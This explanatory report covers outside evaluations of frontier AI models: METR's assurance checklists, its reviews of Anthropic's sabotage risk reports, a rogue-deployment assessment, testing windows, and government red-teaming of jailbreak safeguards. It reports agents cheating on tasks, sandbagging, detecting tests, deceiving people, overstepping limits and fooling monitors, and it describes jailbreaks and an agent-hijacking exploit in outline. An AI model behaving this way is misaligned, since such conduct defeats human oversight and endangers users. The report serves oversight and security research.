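METR introduced its assurance checklist in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025. METR used the checklist to ask OpenAI to confirm the assumptions about the model that mattered most for interpreting the test results. METR left the checklist's exact wording out of the public report, according to Sato, a METR staff member who answered questions on the forum LessWrong.

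METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a similar list of assumptions, which METR gave Anthropic later that summer. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. The table paraphrases the main points and adds why each one matters.

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
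| It did not train the model in a way that would quietly reduce abilities related to autonomy or AI research | METR would be measuring a deliberately weakened model |
| The model has no undisclosed innovation, such as learning during use or a scratchpad that many copies share | METR might test one copy alone when many could work together |
| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it writes | It could plan something without writing the plan down |
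| Nobody rewarded the chain of thought for looking clear or penalised it for mentioning misbehaviour | Innocent-looking reasoning would prove little |
| Nobody saw the model sandbag at any point in training, and monitoring should have caught it | A low score might reflect a choice, not a lack of ability |
| METR's access is enough to get results close to the best ones seen inside the company | METR would underestimate the model |
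| No ability depends on tools, settings or methods that METR lacks | METR could miss that ability completely |
| The company knows of no other reason why the results would mislead, and has withheld nothing essential | METR may have failed to ask the right question |

The checklist has no separate question about training on problems like METR's. The last row might cover it, but METR excluded anything that is "common knowledge about evaluations", and researchers know that such training inflates scores. The omission makes sense because METR wanted an upper limit on the model's dangerous abilities, and training on similar problems usually makes a model look stronger than it is.

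Several answers depend on how thoroughly the developer has investigated. A company that never searched for sandbagging could truthfully report that it had seen none, which is presumably why METR also asked about monitoring. The phrase "no known reason" has the same weakness, because a company that is mistaken about its own model could use it truthfully, though one that is hiding something could not.

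### What the answers added for GPT-5

METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's replies had made it more confident that the results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

METR also used AI to review the reasoning GPT-5 had written during the tests. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose, or "sandbagging". METR gathered this evidence itself, but it still needed OpenAI's answers to know how far to trust the reasoning, since a model that had learned to leave sandbagging out of its written reasoning could look the same as one that never sandbags.

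METR had some evidence that a model's written reasoning is informative. In separate research that summer, it gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the text. A model would therefore find it hard to carry out a complicated scheme without revealing it in its chain of thought. But deciding to get an answer wrong may take so little thought that the model doesn't need to write it down.

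An evaluator working through an API cannot confirm how a company trained its model, so METR's conclusion about GPT-5 rested partly on statements from OpenAI that it could not directly verify. Asking OpenAI was still better than making the same assumptions without asking, and it put the company on record, so METR could point to a specific answer if it later proved false. METR expected this approach to need considerable work as models became more capable.

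### Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or escaping to run outside the company's control. It argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to do much damage, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

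Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft on 20 August 2025 and asked for a public review. METR's job was to look for flaws in Anthropic's argument, rather than build its own case from tests. METR also received a critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and sample data from earlier alignment tests. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about what Apollo had seen in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

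METR then asked for more detail on several of Anthropic's statements, including its checklist answer that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the chain of thought. In response, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

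The correction affected one of the main arguments, Anthropic's view that a model with bad motives would probably reveal them somewhere in its reasoning. METR replied that training might have taught Opus 4 not to mention them, and that simple bad intentions might need no written reasoning at all. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's report, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic had fixed or explained many of the others.

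The two organisations repeated the exercise in early 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and some of the private answers changed its assessment, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks, but that people had done a basic review of those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

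Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another private answer, it told METR that the experiments behind this claim had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

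METR's main objection was that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised that the scenarios were artificial. The model had also cheated on METR's own tasks. METR knew of other misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more to find. It recommended, among other things, that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10 percent to nearly all of its activity.

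METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's comments, so METR published reviews of both the February and March versions. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February version, which covers the report as METR first received it. A review of the corrected version alone would not show how many mistakes the company had made before outside review.

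### A survey that could not rule out the risk

In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's evidence more sharply. In the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the report did "not adequately support its conclusion".

Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company could no longer use them to measure the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

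The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1 percent. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 percent, or letting people give any percentage.

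The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Near the top, Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in its safety policy. The label on the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Three thought the model would probably reach the threshold, and two thought it already could. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to these five but not to those whose answers implied a low risk. Four then changed their answers to the lowest option. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic still reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

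METR had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. Some of the five may have misunderstood the question, as Anthropic believed. But a company that questions only the people who gave alarming answers will tend to remove mistakes that exaggerate the risk and leave those that understate it.

METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers, tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI tools, though they thought the tools made them faster. The trial gives a reason to distrust such judgements in either direction, but it does not show that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6, because the developers' mistake would lead people to overrate a model.

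Anthropic's argument had another gap, which a better survey would not have fixed. The company tried to rule out full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically without it. For example, agents might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. METR thought this could create many of the same dangers as full automation.

Anthropic privately gave METR the survey questions, examples of the model's mistakes and some results from its internal monitoring of the pace of research. METR found this useful but not enough to agree that the risk was very low. It agreed only because it also had its own test results and because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field.

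Nobody has evidence of that kind for a model that only the developer's staff can use. Anthropic's argument did not cover its stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so METR's agreement did not extend to it. If an evaluator had to judge such a model before release, weaknesses in the developer's evidence would matter much more.

METR wrote an updated version of its review that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey count. It again recommended that people read the original.

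Later in 2026, METR compared the public and private versions of another Anthropic risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the public version, from August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was compatible with these figures but conveyed much more certainty than Anthropic had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

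### Four companies and their internal models

Each of these briefings concerned one company. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies regularly and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Tests tied to product launches can miss risks from models that a company uses only internally.

METR tried this approach between 16 February and 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results as its first Frontier Risk Report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

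METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report March* (2026) describes the evidence for each.

METR judged what the agents could do from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents were often very good at software projects whose results are easy to check, including some that would take a human expert weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

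METR judged agents' motives partly from incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. It rated incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide this. METR gave little weight to standard tests of a model's tendencies or to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

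The question of opportunity depended most on information from the companies. METR learned that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out many reasoning steps without writing them in the chain of thought. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Together, these facts made it likely that someone reading an agent's reasoning would notice a complicated plan. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, however, and METR found that they could be disabled or fooled.

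METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved.

### The terms of the pilot

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements and thought the pilot had given it more direct access to non-public information than any previous evaluation.

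But each company could withdraw, without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its information. A company could have read a damaging private report and left without the public ever knowing it took part. The companies with the worst problems would have had the strongest reason to do this. The Frontier Risk Report is good evidence about the four companies that stayed, but it would be risky to assume that other developers are equally safe.

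The companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note in the report.

METR also disclosed that it had held back. It needs good relations with the companies, which influenced both the right to withdraw and how hard it fought particular redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can learn that monitoring quality varied but may not learn whose was worst, which a customer or regulator would want to know.

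These terms may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in an unprecedented exercise. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the evaluator and the public. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR now also names Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot frontier risk assessments.

### Checking a developer's answers

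Evaluators can test some of a developer's statements directly. If a company says its model needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, the evaluator can switch the reasoning off and see whether performance falls. METR ran four benchmarks this way for the Frontier Risk Report. In the same period, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitoring, so METR did not have to rely only on Anthropic's description of the monitoring.

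Evaluators can also check a developer's answers against internal documents, especially those that staff wrote before they knew an outsider would read them. An unredacted report lets an evaluator see whether the public version leaves out anything important. METR could not use these methods for every answer. In 2025, for example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model.

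Employees may know when their company's answer is wrong. During the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to make its checklist answers available to its staff. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately.

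METR had managed only one such interview before it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one person can know only a small part of how a company trains its models. METR also asked whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its safety policy. This was again the company's own account, though a false answer would have been risky if any employee knew otherwise.

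A developer that lied to METR would risk its reputation, its working relationship with METR and the trust of its own staff, but it would face few formal consequences. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports mention no penalty for a false answer, and METR has no power to impose one. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk might apply, but the fine would be small for a large developer. Confidentiality could also make a lie hard to expose. METR could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers in 2025, so outsiders who knew an answer was wrong could not have objected to it.

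Honest mistakes are probably the more common problem. Anthropic was wrong about the pressure on the chain of thought, miscounted its survey and reported results from flawed experiments. METR learned of all three from Anthropic, in one case only after a follow-up question. Admitting these mistakes did Anthropic fairly little harm, since METR still agreed each time that the overall risk was low or very low. A company would find it much harder to volunteer a correction that could delay a valuable model.

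## Time, rate limits and computing budgets for testing

Evaluators need time both to run a developer's model and to follow up on the developer's answers to their questions. In November 2025, METR got OpenAI's answers to the most critical checklist questions about a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, only four days before it sent OpenAI a draft report. The number of times an evaluator can run the model and the time it loses to faults and repairs also affect what it can establish in a test window.

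### How long a test takes

Suppose an evaluator gives a model five tries at each of 100 tasks, and each try takes eight hours. The test needs 4,000 hours of running time. If the developer lets the evaluator run 20 copies of the model at once, the test takes 200 hours, or a little over eight days of continuous running. A week of access would be too short. Ten business days, which span about 288 hours including nights and the weekend, would be enough to run the test once but not twice.

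The number of copies that can run at once depends on the developer's rate limit, a cap on how much an account can send or receive in a given time. If the cap allowed only five copies, the same test would take 800 hours, more than a month. Testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that they often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they soon hit the cap and cannot run large evaluations before release.

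Problems during a test can also reduce the time evaluators have. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. The evaluation nominally lasted two weeks, but METR sent OpenAI its draft on 14 November, two days after the warning.

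Staff also need time to check the results. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Staff also found seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate to about 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither correction changed METR's view that the model posed a low risk, but corrections of this size could matter a great deal for a model close to a danger threshold.

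### What a clean result proves

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, evaluators can set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a behavior never appears in 60 test runs, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below about 5 percent. With 300 runs, that limit falls to about 1 percent. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs in which the behavior never appears.

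METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three invented scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. The model never took the harmful action. By the same formula, the true rate of harmful action in each scenario could still be as high as 26 percent. METR acknowledged that its sample was very limited and drew no confident conclusions from it.

The same arithmetic applies when a model fails a task. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. Across two checkpoints, the model failed all five attempts at each project, yet its true success rate on each could still be as high as 45 percent. Long projects are the best test of whether a model can work on its own, but they are the hardest to repeat often enough for a reliable result.

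Running a test more times does not solve the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and notice when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, 300 clean runs show little about how it would behave elsewhere.

### Computing budgets and the price of hard tasks

Evaluators must also decide how many tokens a model may use on each attempt. If the budget is too small, the model may run out before it finishes a task it could have completed. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had ever used. The budget was this large partly because OpenAI's API lacked a setting for generating several replies at once, so the agent used more tokens for each action. All 385 runs would have used about 12 billion tokens if each had used its full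 budget. The model improved only modestly after the first 5 million tokens of an attempt, so a larger budget would probably have added little.

Evaluators face these limits even when a model's weights are public. When METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025, it gave them 2 million to 8 million tokens per run. It spent about one workday on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones. METR thought Qwen2.5-72B might have done better with a larger budget, but the API was too unreliable for longer runs.

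Hard tasks can be expensive to create. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10 to 20 percent of the US testing centre's annual budget. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it could mean experimenting on other people's systems without their consent.

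### Claude Mythos Preview and the limit of the method

METR's time horizon tests ran into a shortage of hard tasks in March 2026. After timing people on its tasks, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. To estimate h well, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. If the model can do nearly everything in the set, METR cannot tell from the data where the curve starts to fall.

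METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's (2026) update to its method found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, moving from the bottom of the interval to the top, about a 6.5-fold increase, takes about eight months. The result showed that the model was very capable, but left its position on the trend uncertain by several months.

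A longer window would have helped only partly. More attempts at the same tasks reduce the effect of luck, but METR has found that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. When it updated its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Comparisons between models tested on the same tasks are more reliable because the same flaws affect both results.

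Evaluators can write new tasks before a test window opens, but they then have to pay skilled people to complete them, and a 40-hour task takes each person a week of work. The problem also affects released models, which METR can test without a launch deadline. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of public models that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR said it would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5 more confidently.

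### The windows developers have allowed

Complaints about short tests became public in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testing of GPT-4 had taken six months. One tester of a newer model, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, called the change "reckless". The six-month figure probably exaggerates the change for outsiders, since ARC Evals had worked on GPT-4 for only a few weeks.

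METR wrote that month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent software, and that more elicitation could produce higher scores. TechCrunch reported this in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A later correction, reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, clarified that METR had not meant it had less time for o3 than for the earlier model o1.

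In an account of its external testing, OpenAI said that since GPT-4 it had supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints before release. This does not answer the complaint that testers had too little time. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

The table lists windows that developers or evaluators have stated for particular models.

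| Model | Year | Evaluator | Stated window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | METR | Early checkpoint one week before release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | External evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | One week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2025 | METR | Two weeks, including a change of checkpoint | METR |
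| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | METR | Ten business days | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | METR | Ten business days | METR |

None of these windows reached the 20 business days that the EU Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's windows grew longer between early 2025 and late 2026, which seems to conflict with what the testers told Axios. Both could be true, because other evaluators may get less time than METR and the table covers only two developers. METR's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not state a window.

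A fixed testing window also allows fewer runs as models take on longer tasks. If each try in the earlier example took 24 hours instead of eight, the test would last 600 hours, and ten business days would cover slightly less than half of it.

### The cost of delay

A developer that waits four weeks for test results loses four weeks of sales and may lose its lead to a competitor. Customers get the model later too, including security teams that could use it to find flaws in their own software. The developer's staff must also supervise the evaluators for longer.

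In return, the developer and the public get a test that is more likely to find hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. More time also helps them catch false alarms, which could otherwise delay a launch needlessly.

The case for delaying a release until test results are in is strongest when they could change the release decision, as with a large jump in hacking ability. It is much weaker for a minor update to a familiar model. But the developer would have to know which kind of release it has before testing, and tests are partly meant to find unexpected jumps. A short first test could show which kind it is, with an extension if the results are surprising or unclear.

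Developers can also speed up tests without delaying the launch. In the earlier example, raising the limit from five copies to 20 would save 600 hours, or 25 days. The developer would have to reserve computing power that it could otherwise sell or use for research, but for a large company this may cost less than delaying the launch by a month. Access to output probabilities can also help, because evaluators then need fewer runs to get a statistically sound result. Neither measure gives evaluators more time to read transcripts or work out why a test failed, so a minimum window would still be useful.

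Chan told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited API access because companies give access voluntarily. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can't easily insist on another two weeks.

### Testing during training or before internal use

Some evaluators think testing just before a public launch comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad goals could already do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, which partly supports his claim. The break-in shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but not that the models had harmful long-term goals.

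METR has tried to address this problem by forecasting. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had similar models in use about 60 days before release. Its worst-case estimate was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own against human opposition.

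Four months later, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The forecast was about OpenAI's models, assumed no break in the trend and used an older set of tasks that tended to give recent models lower scores, so the new estimate does not refute it. But it shows how quickly a reassuring margin can shrink. A developer that relied on such a forecast for six months could miss a jump in capability that a test during training would have detected.

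Testing during training has its own weaknesses. A half-trained model may not yet have learned to use tools well, so a low score could be falsely reassuring. Developers would have to support outsiders for months, and more people would learn about unreleased models. The tests could also be dangerous. Chan said earlier testing, tighter sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) and better monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a sandbox that can hold something much smarter than its builders.

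Evaluators could run short tests at set points in training and a fuller one before the developer lets its staff use the model widely. With wide internal use, the model may gain access to the company's code and computing power, which it could misuse even if it is never released to customers. Developers might resist a delay to internal use even more than a delay to launch, because it would slow their own research. They might also disagree with evaluators about when internal use begins, since a few engineers usually try a model before other staff get it.

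METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows that evaluators can start well before a launch without delaying it. METR recorded its observations on an early snapshot almost seven weeks before publishing them. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. If the findings had been alarming, Anthropic would have had weeks to respond before the public could use the model. Whether the test came early enough to prevent harm inside the company depends on when Anthropic's staff started using the model.

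## Access for red-teaming safeguards and for independent research

The UK AISI and the US centre also test whether a developer's safeguards would stop someone trying to misuse a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the two institutes deep access for this work, including details of filters that customers never see. Most other researchers have only the public product and risk losing their accounts if they attack it.

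### What a safeguard tester needs

Red-teamers testing the safeguards need the product as customers will get it, with every protection running, whereas evaluators measuring ability want a helpful-only model. The developer layers these protections by training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations with classifiers, and banning users who keep trying to get around them.

Several layers of safeguards are much better than one only if they fail on different attacks. Suppose refusals and classifiers each stop 90 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, 1 percent get through (0.1 × 0.1), but if the same attacks beat both, 10 percent do. OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to avoid shared weaknesses. Testers have to attack the complete product to check whether this worked.

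Red-teamers also need an exemption from account bans. But bans are a safeguard too, so testers have to record how often the system flags them and use that to estimate whether a real attacker would have kept an account long enough to succeed.

Testers work faster when they know the details of the filters. A tester who sees only a blocked reply cannot tell which layer blocked it. Criminals can spend months on trial and error, but a tester may have two weeks. However, a tester who succeeds with inside information has shown only that a weakness exists, not that an outsider would find it.

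### What the institutes received and found in 2025

In May 2025 the UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the institute received:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet in use
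- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- the company's internal guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations

OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers and disabled some safeguards so they could attack the remaining safeguards separately. The two teams met about once a week. The institute reported what it had broken, OpenAI strengthened the system, and the institute attacked it again.

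The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's software, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. Testing the complete product was especially useful because the institute found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check, which it would have missed by testing the model alone.

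By the end, the institute needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, and its attempts set off many flags. It judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. According to OpenAI, its monitoring would probably have noticed a real attacker and led to a ban. That is plausible for someone with one account, but an attacker who spread the attempts over many accounts might have avoided a ban for longer.

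Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks, and let them test these on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the versions ranged from a completely unprotected model to one with full safeguards, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and adapt it to each stronger version. Anthropic also shared the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses, the specific requests it prohibits and the classifiers' live scores, which testers could use to see how close a blocked attempt came to succeeding.

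The institutes found weaknesses before and after the models' release. Anthropic patched some of them individually. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would not have stopped others like it.

The US centre investigated a different danger, that an attacker might turn ChatGPT Agent against its own user. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025. The team found two new security flaws but at first thought nobody could exploit them. It later combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. A team that knew only conventional software security might have dismissed the flaws as harmless. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user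 was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

### How many hours a bypass takes

Testers often measure a safeguard by how long an expert needs to defeat it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The first attack succeeded on 98 percent of requests and the second on 89 percent. These rates count how often the models complied, but their answers may have been wrong or of no use to a beginner.

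The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and progress was very uneven:

- Between two recent models from different companies, the time needed for the same type of request differed about tenfold.
- In one model, biological requests took 5 hours and another type of harmful request took 10 minutes.
- A model with public weights took 20 minutes, against 5 hours for a well-defended closed model.

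More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A good result in biology is therefore weak evidence of how strong the same company's safeguards against hacking are.

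In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute could read the monitor's chain of thought, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' live decisions. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

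OpenAI's other tests of the same model seem more reassuring. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June 2026, and before launch OpenAI fixed everything they reported. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks. Using the best one it found, the model solved 83 percent of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, 10 percent with the initial safeguards and none after further changes. OpenAI had therefore blocked that jailbreak, but the UK AISI's results are better evidence about jailbreaks that nobody had reported yet, since it kept finding new ones after each repair.

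The time needed for a bypass has not risen steadily, but the figures are hard to compare because they cover different subjects and the testers did not always have the same inside information. Expert hours may also become a poor measure as attacks become automated. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such an attack might take little human time but a lot of computing power and thousands of flagged requests, so a useful result would include all three.

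OpenAI reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰) and a more than 99 percent chance with Sol. Classifiers still have to catch what the model does not refuse, and bans have to limit the number of attempts.

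### Who learns about a weakness

The institutes report weaknesses to the developer first, because publishing a working jailbreak before the fix would help criminals. The public heard about the 2025 work on 12 September, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a notice from NIST were much shorter and refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

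The fullest public accounts of safeguard red-teaming come from the companies whose safeguards failed, and those companies have a reason to emphasise the fixes. The UK AISI's trends report is more independent, but it does not name the models, so a hospital choosing between two products cannot learn from it which company's safeguards testers broke in 10 minutes.

OpenAI was more candid in the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It disclosed that the institute could not verify one set of repairs and expected to find more jailbreaks after another set. Neither disclosure would help an attacker much, so other developers could publish the same kind of information.

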